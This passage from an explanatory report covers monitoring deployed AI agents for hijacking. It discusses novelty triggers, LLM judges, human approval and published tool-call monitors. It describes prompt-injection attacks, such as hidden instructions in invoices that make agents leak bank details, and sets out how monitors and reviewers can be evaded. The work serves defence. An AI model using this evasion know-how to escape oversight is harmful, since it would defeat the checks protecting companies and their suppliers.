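One impostor at first used only commands that the victim had typed before. These included sed, ln and sh, but the impostor kept typing them in an order the victim had never used. The uniqueness score fell, while the methods that looked at the order of commands raised alarms. This is direct evidence for running a sequence rule alongside a rule for new tools.

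Detection was also slow. With every method set to a 1% false alarm rate, most caught 15–30% of the intrusions within the first 100 commands and 40–50% within about 1,000, which is enough calls for an invoice agent to do a great deal of damage.

### Two suspicious features at once

Some later systems reduced the alerts to a few a day by requiring a second suspicious feature. In *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) looked for emails that trick a particular employee into typing a password on a fake page. Their data covered almost four years of email at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with more than 370 million messages and fewer than ten known successful attacks.

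Over 40% of sender names in the data appeared on exactly one email. Ho and colleagues calculated that treating new names as a warning sign would have produced more than 1.1 million alerts, or over 750 a day, even after excluding senders who later became regular correspondents. Regular correspondents also sent about 1.35 million emails from an address that was new for their name.

The researchers reasoned that, to succeed, an attacker has to win the reader's trust and then get the reader to open a page the attacker controls. They therefore considered only emails in which someone had clicked a link, about 0.5% of the total, and checked both the sender and the link. For the link, they counted earlier visits to its domain by anyone at the laboratory, and the days between the first visit and the email's arrival. The sender checks depended on the type of impersonation. For example, if the sender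 was unknown, they counted the earlier days on which email had come from that name and that address.

They then ranked each email by how many others were no more suspicious on any feature. An email from an unknown sender with a link to a domain nobody has visited outranks one from a sender seen on two days with a link to a domain visited five times. If the first email linked to a popular news site instead, it would not necessarily outrank the second. Standard anomaly detectors often flag an email that is extreme in just one respect. Using the same features, they needed at least nine times as many alerts to catch the same attacks.

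The system raised fewer than ten alerts a day on average, and an analyst could check a month's alerts in 15 minutes. It caught six of the seven known successful attacks, nine failed attacks, and two successful attacks the laboratory had not known about. Those two show that the laboratory's list of attacks was incomplete, so the share of all attacks that the system caught is unknown.

Whether a destination looks new depends on how broadly it is defined. In the study, more than half of the links people clicked had never been visited before, so treating each full web address as a destination would have made most clicks look new. A broader definition, such as the domain of a large hosting company, would have given attackers' sites the reputation of every other site hosted there. Ho and colleagues used the full host name, which lies between the two and would probably suit an agent's web destinations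 as well.

*Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to attackers who break into one computer inside a company and then move to others. It used 15 months of data from Dropbox, a file-storage company, covering about 780 million logins between internal machines. Removing routine automated logins and other records that gave no meaningful access left 3.5 million. Flagging every connection that had not occurred in recent history would still have produced over 24,000 alerts, or about 53 a day. Employees had ordinary reasons for new connections, such as taking a turn on call or returning from a long holiday.

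Hopper looks for a new destination combined with a change of credentials. It links logins into chains and traces each chain back to the user whose computer it started from. Suppose an attacker controls Alice's laptop, uses her account to reach a server, steals Bob's password there and uses it to reach a second server. Each login could look normal for its account, but Hopper raises an alert because the chain began with Alice, switched to Bob's credentials and ended on a machine Alice had never used. When the logs don't make clear whether Alice or Bob made the last login, Hopper ranks the possible chains by rarity and flags the most suspicious.

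Hopper detected 309 of 327 attacks, with about nine false alarms a day. All the attacks were simulated except one, an exercise by Dropbox's own red team, which Hopper caught. An earlier detector, which looked for unusual logins without tracing chains, raised nearly eight times as many false alarms to catch the same number. Limited to about as many false alarms as Hopper, it caught 48% of the attacks.

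A detector that raises only a few alerts a day can still have low precision. Over 13 months of real data, Hopper raised 3,560 false alarms, and the only known attack was the red-team exercise. Hopper is still useful because staff can check nine alerts a day, even though nearly all of them will be false.

Of 82 simulated attacks that followed only connections legitimate users had made before, Hopper caught 75, because a route familiar to the company could be new to the person whose laptop the attack started from. Hopper missed 18 attacks overall. Nine escaped because the logs contained wrong details about machines or their owners, and the other nine followed connections that the legitimate users had made on at least three earlier days. Raising the budget for uncertain chains from five alerts a day to eleven would have caught the second nine. Hopper also ignores direct logins by users or from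 machines in their first week, which avoids false alarms while there is little history to compare against but leaves a gap for attackers.

For the invoice agents, the second feature could be the message's contents. The 500 agents make about 400 calls a day to new destinations. If 2% of these harmless calls also contained bank details, a rule requiring both features would raise eight false alarms a day instead of 400. It would still catch an upload of every supplier's details to a criminal's server. It would miss the same file sent to the hijacked mailbox at Northgate, because Northgate is a familiar destination. A rule that requires two features can never catch more attacks than either feature would alone, so both should be hard for an attacker to avoid.

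A change of credentials is a poor choice for that second feature in many agent attacks. The invoice agent already has permission to read supplier records and send email, so a hijacker doesn't need anyone else's password. A closer equivalent is a change in where the agent's instructions come from, from the finance director to a line hidden in an invoice. One way to look for this is to trace the source of each value in a call, as Sequeira and colleagues do.

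### Where the comparison with customers fails

Sign-in systems work largely because they can ask the real user. Services mostly do this by verifying an email address, according to *Evaluation of Risk-based Re-Authentication Methods* (2020). Someone who has stolen only a password can't read the emailed code, but the invoice agent reads the company's email as part of its job, so a hijacked agent may be able to find the code and enter it. Asking the agent whether it meant to make the upload is no better, since the agent chose to make it. The overseer can ask the finance director, who may recognise a new supplier but is unlikely to know why the agent called a particular web service.

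Customers also help to label fraud. When phone customers disputed strange calls on a bill, the company marked the calls it refunded as fraudulent. These labels had errors, because staff usually refunded a whole range of dates and gave the customer the benefit of the doubt, but there were enough labels to train DC-1. Some agent failures would produce similar complaints, such as a supplier asking about a missing payment. But stolen bank details may never be traced to the agent, so a log with no confirmed incidents is weak evidence that nothing happened.

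Dropbox was in much the same position, with no known real attack of the kind Hopper is designed to detect. Its researchers had to start from what attackers need to do and write their own test attacks. Overseers of agents will probably have to do the same, and their measured recall will depend on how well they imagine real attackers.

A bank can compare millions of customers who mostly act independently. A company running 500 copies of an invoice agent can compare them too, but the same planted text can reach every copy. If a supplier's bill template contains a hidden instruction, hundreds of agents may contact the same criminal's server on the same morning. Once those calls enter the baseline, any score that treats widely used destinations as safer, as the uniqueness method does with commands, could make the server look more normal with each attack. The phishing detector is partly protected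 because it counts the days since anyone first visited a domain, so a server that 300 agents began contacting this morning would still be new.

An agent can also do all its damage at once. In Fawcett and Provost's calculation, missed phone fraud cost 40 cents a minute, so an alarm at the end of the day could still prevent most of a long fraud. One upload by an agent can expose every supplier's bank details, and an alert an hour later can't undo it. *Detecting Fraud in the Real World* notes that phone companies already had to screen each call "faster than calls are being placed". An agent's overseer can check a destination against a list that quickly, but a person can't review the result before the agent's next action unless the agent waits.

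Delaying an agent is easier than delaying a customer. Fawcett and Provost warned that alarms based on heavy use would annoy the phone company's best customers, but a delay won't annoy an invoice agent. Most bills can also wait a few hours, so delaying first payments should transfer well to invoice agents. Delays would be less suitable for an agent that answers customers' questions, because someone is waiting for each reply.

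Attackers will adjust to whatever overseers choose. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, observe that fraudsters usually find ways around preventive measures if they have enough time. The most informed attacker in the LinkedIn study knew the victim's country and browser. A hijacker who controls an agent may learn much more, because the agent can have access to its instructions, recent messages and supplier list. The hijacker could then choose a familiar destination, as in the Northgate theft, and the trigger would find nothing new.

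The best systems for an agent's overseer to copy are therefore the phishing detector and Hopper, which ranked events without the user's help or a supply of confirmed attacks. Their alert counts are more relevant than the sign-in studies' catch rates, because both systems sent alerts to staff with limited time. Each also looked for one well-understood type of attack, an advantage the overseer may lack. A hijacked agent might leak data, change a payment or delete records, and each of these would probably need its own second feature.

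## What the trigger sets off: records, second opinions, delays and human approval

The phishing detector and Hopper worked partly because they sent staff only a few alerts a day. The 500 invoice agents produce about 400 first-time events a day, far too many to treat as emergencies. The overseer needs to handle most of them with little effort and needs a rule for when the agent has to wait.

### Six responses and when to use them

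Checking an action before it runs slows down legitimate work, but it can prevent harm that a later check, which adds no delay, could only limit. The table lists six responses, roughly from least to most burdensome, and shows the effect of each when a hijacked invoice agent tries to upload a file to an unknown domain.

| Response | Timing | Main cost | Effect on the upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller logging | During and after | Storage | Preserves evidence |
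| Added risk score | After | A little computation | Makes the agent's next odd action more likely to reach a person |
| LLM judge | Before or after | One or more model calls | Can stop the upload if the agent waits for the verdict |
| Delay | Before | Late work | Gives someone time to object |
| Human approval | Before | Staff time and late work | Stops the upload if the person recognises the problem |
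| Suspended access | Usually after | All the agent's work stops | Prevents a second upload |

If the company starts recording full text only when the upload begins, the log won't include the invoice with the hidden instruction, which the agent read several calls earlier. The company can avoid this by holding the full text of recent calls for an hour, then deleting it unless there has been an alert. The extra records may contain the suppliers' bank details, so they need as much protection as the original files.

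A risk score is useful against attacks that take several steps. A new destination might add three points to an agent's score and a new file type two, with the points expiring after a day. Staff would look only at agents with seven points or more. An agent that contacted one new supplier wouldn't reach that total, but a hijacked agent that tried three new servers within a day would.

Whether the agent should wait depends mainly on whether someone can undo the action. Let q be the chance that a flagged action is bad, D the extra damage from finding out afterwards instead of beforehand, and C the cost of waiting and checking. Waiting is worthwhile if qD exceeds C. In the earlier figures, about one first-time event in 5,000 was bad, so q is about 1/5,000. If leaking every supplier's bank details would cost $500,000 and nobody could reverse it, qD is about $100, well above the cost of a few minutes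 of someone's time. If a mistake in a supplier's postal address would cost $50 to correct, qD is about one cent, and a log entry is enough.

A case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), applies similar reasoning. The software company Dayos built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

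- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, were low in severity and fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- About 30%, such as corrections to the way two systems exchange data, were partly reversible. The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it.
- About 10%, such as security changes, were severe and hard to reverse. The agent doesn't touch them.

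The audits matter because a reversible mistake stays in place until someone notices it. Dayos assigns requests to these tiers by type, whether or not they are new. A company could add a novelty trigger that moves a request up one tier the first time it appears. The first request for access to a particular system, for example, would then go to an engineer.

A delay can also make some irreversible actions reversible for a while. A mail server can hold an outgoing message for an hour before sending it, and a database can mark a record as deleted and erase it a month later. Banks' delays on first payments to new accounts work the same way.

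### Three vendors' approaches

Google Cloud's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, analyses an agent's logs separately from its work so that the agent doesn't have to wait. Statistical tests and small machine-learning models first look for outliers. A reasoning model then examines the sessions they flag and gives a verdict with an explanation. A third layer examines individual tool calls, with their parameters and history. Customers have to switch on the analysis for each agent and let the logs capture the full text of prompts and responses.

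Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* that each finding comes with a severity level and recommended actions. In one example, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The calls cause no errors and break no explicit policy, but the pattern is unusual. A novelty trigger that recorded only tools and destinations would miss this, since every call after the first is familiar. Google's statistical layer is therefore broader than a novelty trigger. However, because the analysis runs on logs, a file may already have been stolen by the time the system reports a finding.

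Microsoft's Entra ID Protection learns each agent's normal activity in Microsoft's identity system and flags departures from it. Its agent detections all run offline, after the activity has happened. They include alerts for access to unfamiliar resources, sudden rises in sign-ins, and failed attempts to reach resources the agent isn't authorised to use. An administrator who investigates an alert has four options.

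| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| Confirm compromise | Sets the agent's risk to high |
| Confirm safe | Clears the risk and tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity |
| Dismiss risk | Clears this alert, but the system goes on flagging similar activity |
| Disable | Prevents all sign-ins by the agent |

If the company has set up an access rule for high-risk agents, confirming a compromise also blocks the agent from the resources the rule covers. This can stop an attacker who needs further access, but the unfamiliar access that caused the alert has already happened. The system monitors sign-ins and access to resources rather than the content of each tool call. It would probably not flag the invoice agent for emailing the bank details to Northgate, because the agent uses the mail system every day.

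The difference between "confirm safe" and "dismiss risk" matters for first-time events. Suppose the invoice agent opens the payroll folder once because the finance director asked it to. The access was harmless, but the company would want another alert if the agent opened the folder again, so the administrator should dismiss the risk instead of confirming it as safe.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends investigating performance anomalies such as slow responses automatically, sending behavioural anomalies to human review, and immediately escalating anything relevant to security. It warns that treating every anomaly as equally urgent causes alert fatigue, so that teams start to ignore real problems. A first-time destination is a behavioural anomaly and possibly a security one, so a company following this advice literally would send all 400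 of the invoice agents' daily events to people. Reviewing them would take the six hours and forty minutes calculated earlier.

AWS also describes how to suspend an agent. Automated software first saves a copy of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations. It then blocks the agent's credentials and notifies the systems that depend on the agent so they can switch to a safe alternative. Stopping the program without blocking its credentials isn't enough, because someone could restart it with the same permissions. AWS recommends requiring several people to authorise the agent's return, and testing the whole procedure every quarter.

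A novelty trigger should not set off a suspension by itself. The 500 agents average 0.8 first-time events each per day. If these events are spread evenly and independently, 55% of the agents (1 − e⁻⁰·⁸) will have at least one on any given day. The company would suspend more than half its agents every day, almost always without good reason.

### Rules that call for a check beforehand

Singapore's guidance goes further than the vendors' monitoring products by including unusual behaviour as a reason to ask a person first. Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, published on 20 May 2026, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for outlier behaviour, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, adds that automated systems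 that flag anomalous behaviour can assist human oversight.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore followed on 3 July with a proposal for financial agents, including ones that start payments. Fintech News Singapore reports that its framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), sets out how an institution can, before an agent acts, authorise the action, trigger human review and record the decision. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

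One reasonable way to define outlier behaviour is as anything an agent does for the first time. But a company that asked reviewers to approve every such event would soon exhaust them, so it first needs a way to reduce how many they see.

### What a second stage gains and loses

In the earlier example, an LLM judge reviews the trigger's alerts and is assumed to clear 99% of the false ones. If it clears only 95%, people receive about 20 false alerts a day instead of four. If the trigger catches only 70% of bad cases and the judge flags 90% of those, the two stages together catch 63% of bad cases (0.7 × 0.9).

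If R₁ is the trigger's recall and R₂ is the judge's recall on the bad cases the trigger passes to it, total recall is R₁R₂. The false-positive rates multiply in the same way. The table compares four arrangements for the invoice agents' 100,000 calls a day, assuming the judge's error rates are the same for all kinds of calls.

| Arrangement | Calls judged per day | False alerts for people per day | Recall |
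|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger only | 0 | 400 | 70% |
| Judge only | 100,000 | 5,000 | 90% |
| Trigger, then judge | 400 | 20 | 63% |
| Trigger or a sensitive-action rule, then judge | 1,000 | 50 | 76.5% |

The judge cannot catch bad cases that the trigger misses, so even a perfect judge would raise total recall only from 63% to 70%. Widening the first stage helps more. In the last row, the company also sends the judge every change to a supplier's bank details and every email with a large attachment, whether or not it is new. This rule is assumed to add 600 harmless calls a day and catch half of the bad cases that the trigger misses. The first stage then catches 85% of bad cases, and the judge flags 90% of those.

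The judge's 90% recall has to be measured on first-time events. The trigger selects an unusual sample of attacks, so a judge's published recall may be higher or lower than its recall on that sample. For example, the trigger readily flags a payment to a new account on a fake invoice, but the judge may not classify it as an attack. Measured accuracy also varies widely between judges.

Filtering also makes it practical for the agent to wait for a verdict. If each verdict takes five seconds, holding 400 calls a day delays the agents by about 33 minutes in total, while holding all 100,000 would delay them by 139 hours. The company could therefore have the judge check first-time events before they go ahead, or at least the irreversible ones, and leave the rest of the log for later analysis.

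Few of the 20 daily alerts will flag real attacks. If there is one bad call every ten days, as before, about one alert in 320 is correct.

### Approval fatigue and permissions that last

A person who approves everything in this queue will be right 99.7% of the time and will rarely get any sign that an approval was wrong. People therefore get used to saying yes and stop reading the requests, which is known as approval fatigue. If tired reviewers stop only 80% of the bad actions that reach them, total recall falls from 63% to about 50%.

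IMDA raises the related problem of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has worked well in the past. A reliable invoice agent will make this worse because almost every unusual thing it does turns out to be fine. IMDA recommends auditing how effective human approvals are and adding automated monitoring. The company could audit approvals by mixing staged bad requests into the queue, such as a payment to an account that belongs to no supplier, and counting how many the reviewers approve. With only a handful of real attacks a year, it would otherwise have almost no data on how well its reviewers perform.

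Reviewers can also reduce the number of requests by granting lasting permission. Many agent tools offer a choice between allowing an action once and no longer being asked about it. Someone tired of approving requests has good reason to choose the second option, and a hijacked agent can then use that permission too.

A novelty trigger can create lasting permissions that nobody chose to grant. If a reviewer approves one upload to a new supplier's server and the company adds the server to the baseline, later uploads there will not set off the trigger, even though the reviewer considered only the first file.

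IMDA advises that an agent's authorisations should be limited in scope, restricted to a period or session, and not transferable to other agents. The same limits would suit approvals of first-time events. The request could state what the approval would cover, such as "PDF uploads to this server until 31 March", and let the reviewer choose something narrower. A one-off approval would allow the action without adding it to the baseline.

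### Reviewers who don't know the territory

A first-time event may also be unfamiliar to the person who has to judge it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that unfamiliarity can make people more willing to trust an agent. They interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about supervising coding agents. Developers working with a language or library they didn't know tended to accept the agent's approach because they couldn't evaluate it. One said of an unfamiliar library, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another released a feature in a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line of the code and finding that it looked legitimate.

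A novelty trigger would send such reviewers requests that they are poorly equipped to judge. However, an action that is new to the agent can be familiar to the reviewer. The finance director may have known a supplier for years that is new to the agent, and still be unable to assess a new kind of database command. The company should therefore choose the reviewer according to what is new. New suppliers could go to the purchasing department and new commands to an engineer.

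In the interviews, developers often treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, although some had noticed differences between its explanations and its actions. This suggests that an alert should show the actual call, the destination and the text the agent had just read, with the agent's explanation only as an extra. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and had more confidence when they agreed. Agreement is weak evidence if both run on the same model, because they may make the same mistake or be misled by the same planted text.

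Very few of the developers watched their agents closely at work, and most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning. They relied on cues such as an unusually long run, and preferred to review the result afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly and were easy to check. The finding that so few developers watched closely supports having software decide when a person should look.

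The study shows how some people work but does not measure how often reviewers approve bad actions. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all 17 were reviewing agents they had set to work themselves. Agents have taken on much longer tasks since the study. A fraud analyst whose job is to question payments may be less trusting than these developers but would have the same difficulty with an unfamiliar kind of action.

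### A guarantee about events that have never happened

Some theoretical work proves that an agent can stay safe by handing unfamiliar decisions to a trusted person. The proofs apply to learning agents with a particular design and show what such a guarantee requires.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that considers many possible models of the world and updates its confidence in each as it makes observations. At every step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then finds the plan with the best worst-case expected result across those models. It can either follow that plan or defer to a mentor, who chooses the action. It is more likely to defer when the mentor might do much better than the plan, and it always defers when every plan has a worst-case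 value of zero.

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as sending bank details to a stranger. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c·w),

the agent will never be the one to make E happen for the first time. Either the mentor's choice causes it or it never occurs. Here w is the agent's initial confidence in the true model of the world. The number c compares this with its initial confidence in a variant of the true model, in which all reward stops forever once E happens. If w is 1% and c is 10%, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.999%.

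The proof relies on the true model and its variant predicting exactly the same observations until E happens. The agent's experience can't rule out the variant, so with a high enough β, the variant stays among the models the agent considers. Under the variant, causing E is worth nothing, so the agent either does something else or defers. Nobody has to describe E to the agent in advance, and the same is true of attacks and a novelty trigger. Cohen and Hutter also show that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls towards zero.

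These results depend on several assumptions.

- The agent's set of models includes the true one, and its set of possible mentors includes the real one.
- A program with limited time and memory can determine whether E has happened.
- Real rewards always stay above some positive minimum.
- The mentor can be trusted not to cause E.

Cohen and Hutter say that the calculation is intractable except with very simple sets of models. Today's language-model agents don't keep an explicit list of world models or choose plans by their worst case, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The idealised agent defers when its own calculations favour deferring, but a hijacked invoice agent has no reason to ask for help. An external novelty trigger can force a request for help, but only when an action differs from past actions in a way that the trigger's labels record.

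The theorem also allows gradual change. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much. For any β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. Each choice has a precedent, but the agent's proportion of heads to tails differs from the mentor's.

### A guarantee about asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that must avoid irreparable mistakes while still learning and can ask a mentor for help. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so an agent that is 99.99% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

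Their first theorem shows that if the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of steps grows, meaning it may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and lets the correct action in each be independent of the others. An agent that rarely asks never gets an answer for most regions and has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the agent makes many of them.

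The positive theorem adds an assumption that the mentor's way of choosing actions belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Both theorems also assume what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. If x is the present situation, x′ an earlier one, π(x) the mentor's action in x and μ the chance of avoiding catastrophe, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

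where L is a constant. This means that advice from a similar situation is almost as safe as advice about the present one.

Under these conditions, the agent's regret and the share of steps in which it asks for help can both fall to zero. The agent keeps a list of the situations it has asked about and the mentor's answers. It predicts what the mentor would do now, then finds the most similar situation on the list in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help.

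This is a novelty test whose baseline contains only the mentor's answers. The agent's unreviewed actions never count as precedents, whereas everything the agent has done counts as familiar in an ordinary log. The agent also asks for help at random, even in familiar situations, because its predictions may be wrong there too. An overseer could copy both features by adding only reviewed actions to the baseline and randomly checking some familiar actions.

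The number of questions is a serious obstacle, though. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on questions over T steps grows as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring the bound's other factors, this gives about 100,000 questions for a million steps when n is 1 and 720,000 when n is 10. Describing an invoice agent's situation, including all the text it has read, would take far more than ten numbers.

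Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee to agents that must also do their jobs well in a world where some mistakes have permanent effects. The exponent is slightly better, at (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), which gives about 530,000 questions in a million steps when n is 10. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest starting with recorded examples, which could greatly reduce the number of questions.

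The 2025 algorithm also has to measure the similarity of situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. For the invoice agent, a criminal's account number may differ from a supplier's by one digit, so by most measures a safe payment and an unsafe one are almost identical. Local generalisation would hold only if the measure put them far apart, and designing such a measure would require knowing in advance which small differences matter.

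All these guarantees depend on how good the mentor is. The 2024 paper argues that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such person exists. A reviewer who is tired, or who trusts the agent because the subject is unfamiliar, doesn't meet that standard. Unlike most reviewers, the mentor in these models chooses the action instead of approving the agent's proposal. A company could do the same for its riskiest first-time events. When an invoice contains a new account number, the reviewer could phone the supplier and type in the number the supplier gives, without first seeing the agent's version. The payment would go ahead only if the two numbers matched.

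## How well monitors of tool calls catch hijacked agents

Today's agents aren't guaranteed to ask for help, so overseers need experiments to measure how many hijacks a monitor catches. Researchers collect recorded runs of an agent, some harmless and some hijacked, and count how many of each the monitor flags. What the resulting score means depends on the data the monitor learned from.

TraceAegis and Dang's automaton-based Praetor learn only from harmless runs and treat departures from them as suspect, so their results show how well novelty alone works as a signal. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) comes close to such a test. It trained its detector on good runs but used artificial bad ones to set the alarm threshold.

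Agent-Sentry also learns from labelled attacks, as do the detectors compared in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026). TrajAD is a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples to verify agents' runs. The scores of all these detectors partly reflect how well they recognise bad runs similar to those in their training data. AlignmentCheck, an LLM judge from Meta, needs no training on recorded runs, because it compares each action with the user's request.

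### Learning the normal order of tools

Liu, Ruan and colleagues designed TraceAegis for overseers who can't see an agent's prompts or reasoning. It needs only a log of tool calls with their inputs, outputs and order. One of the two agents in *TraceAegis* directs patients to hospital departments, and the method handles this agent in five steps.

1. Recover the order of the tools. Each tool gets a level, starting from its earliest position in any harmless run, and the method adjusts the levels until they fit all the runs. The agent fetches a list of accepted symptoms (level 1), asks which departments are suitable (level 2) and then fetches each department's checklist (level 3). Some runs consult orthopaedics before psychiatry and others do the reverse, so both belong on level 3.
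2. Split the runs into units. A run that consults both departments becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry.
3. Derive rules. A language model notes the conditions under which each unit occurred, such as knee pain leading to orthopaedics. It then merges units that use the same tools, giving a rule that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
4. Check the structure of a new run. TraceAegis splits the run in the same way and flags it if any unit is new.
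5. Check the meaning. If every unit is familiar, a language model compares the run with the rules. It should flag a run that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

Splitting the runs prevents many false alarms. The hospital agent can consult 18 departments, which makes 306 ordered pairs, and a baseline of whole runs would treat each pair as new the first time it appeared. After splitting, 18 units cover all 306 pairs.

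Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on this agent and on one that files a company's purchase requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. In half of the abnormal runs, the sequence of tools was new, because the user had asked for something outside the agent's job or a tool had returned a malicious instruction. The other half used a familiar sequence but had the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. Many of these could be ordinary mistakes, so the test covers more than hijacking.

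The researchers report F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). An F1 of 1 means the detector caught every bad case without a false alarm. Using the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis scored 0.965 for the hospital agent and 0.932 for the purchasing agent. (The paper's introduction gives 0.93 for healthcare and 0.96 for purchasing, apparently with the two swapped.) DeepSeek-V3 without TraceAegis scored 0.850 and 0.842.

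| Agent | New sequences caught, of 150 | Familiar sequences with wrong content caught, of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 141 | 148 |
| Purchasing | 150 | 130 |

For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 new sequences with each of the five language models tested. It caught between 64 and 130 content errors, depending on the model. In that setting, the structural check is therefore more dependable than the content check, which relies on how well the model reads the content.

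In another test at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies in an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one of these anomalies, a hidden instruction made the agent write its report before finishing its checks, which was a new order for two routine steps. Liu and colleagues don't say how many harmless runs TraceAegis flagged at the company, so it's unclear how much work its alerts would create.

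Praetor describes each call by the names of its tool and up to three tools before it. It lets a call through only if the harmless runs contain the same step and the arguments stay within limits learned for that step. Numbers can go up to 5% beyond the range seen before, text must be close in meaning to earlier text, and sensitive values such as file paths must match an earlier value exactly. Praetor would block an invoice agent's payment that was far larger than any before, even if the calls came in the usual order.

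Praetor discards a state if the harmless runs continued from it fewer than three times. It may therefore treat an action that occurred only once or twice as new, whereas a simple list of past actions would treat it as familiar.

Dang tested Praetor on simulated agents from the Agent Security Bench, attempting each of five types of attack 1,000 times per agent. For three agents with structured jobs, such as customer service, 79.0% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.2% with Praetor. Agents with more open-ended work were harder to protect. With Praetor, 8.6% of attacks succeeded against a travel planner and 12.6% against a research assistant, whose harmless runs varied more.

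Praetor also made 2.0% of harmless tasks fail. This was two failures in the 100 harmless runs Dang had set aside for the measurement, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The harmless runs came from ToolBench and the attacks did not, so some attacks may have looked new partly because of their source. That would make Praetor look better than it is.

In another experiment, Dang varied the length of the tool sequence that Praetor remembered and tested it on 200 attacks that began with three ordinary steps. All of the attacks succeeded when Praetor remembered only one previous tool, 45% succeeded when it remembered two, and none succeeded when it remembered three. Remembering four tools raised the share of failed harmless tasks to 3.2%, and remembering five raised it to 7.1%, because more of the agent's normal work then looked new.

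### What labelled attacks add

Harmless runs also contain new sequences, so a detector could do better if it distinguished the kinds of departure that tend to be dangerous. Sequeira and colleagues used labelled attacks to build this distinction into Agent-Sentry. One version runs eleven hand-written tests on each call, and eight of them check for departures from harmless runs. One of these eight gives a warning if the agent takes two actions in a row that never followed each other in a harmless run.

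Agent-Sentry searches the labelled runs for combinations of test results that occurred only in harmless calls, only in attacks, or in both, and uses them to allow a call, block it or send it for further checks. A warning from one test doesn't block a call, because each test alone would make too many mistakes. A call that matches no combination goes ahead, so this version can let through unprecedented behaviour that a novelty trigger would flag.

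The hand-written version blocked 95.3% of attacks and let 89.3% of harmless runs finish. The earlier figures of 96.8% and 96.4% came from a version that used the labelled runs to learn how to weigh 17 features. All these figures come from runs that Sequeira and colleagues generated themselves.

Both versions interfered with far more harmless work on the original tasks of AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn. The learned version still blocked 90.9% of attacks, but only 64.4% of harmless runs finished. The hand-written version blocked 95.0% of attacks, and 79.1% of harmless runs finished. One reason was that users often made requests like "pay the bill" and left all the details in a file, so harmless values came from the same kind of source as an attacker's. Another was that Agent-Sentry flagged new tool sequences in some harmless runs as anomalous. The test included only 126 harmless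 runs, but the drop is probably too large to be due to chance.

The paper's abstract gives better figures for these benchmarks, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless runs allowed, but Sequeira and colleagues tested the rules on the same runs they had derived them from. When they held some runs back for testing, the rules blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless runs.

On the researchers' own runs, Agent-Sentry's last layer, an LLM judge, did about as well alone as the whole system. With a carefully tuned prompt, the judge alone blocked 95.4% of attacks and let 98.0% of harmless runs finish. With an untuned prompt, the figures fell to 75.5% and 82.0%. The earlier layers mainly saved time, but they also made the results less dependent on the prompt. The full system added about 0.07 seconds to a run, while the judge alone added 2.4 seconds.

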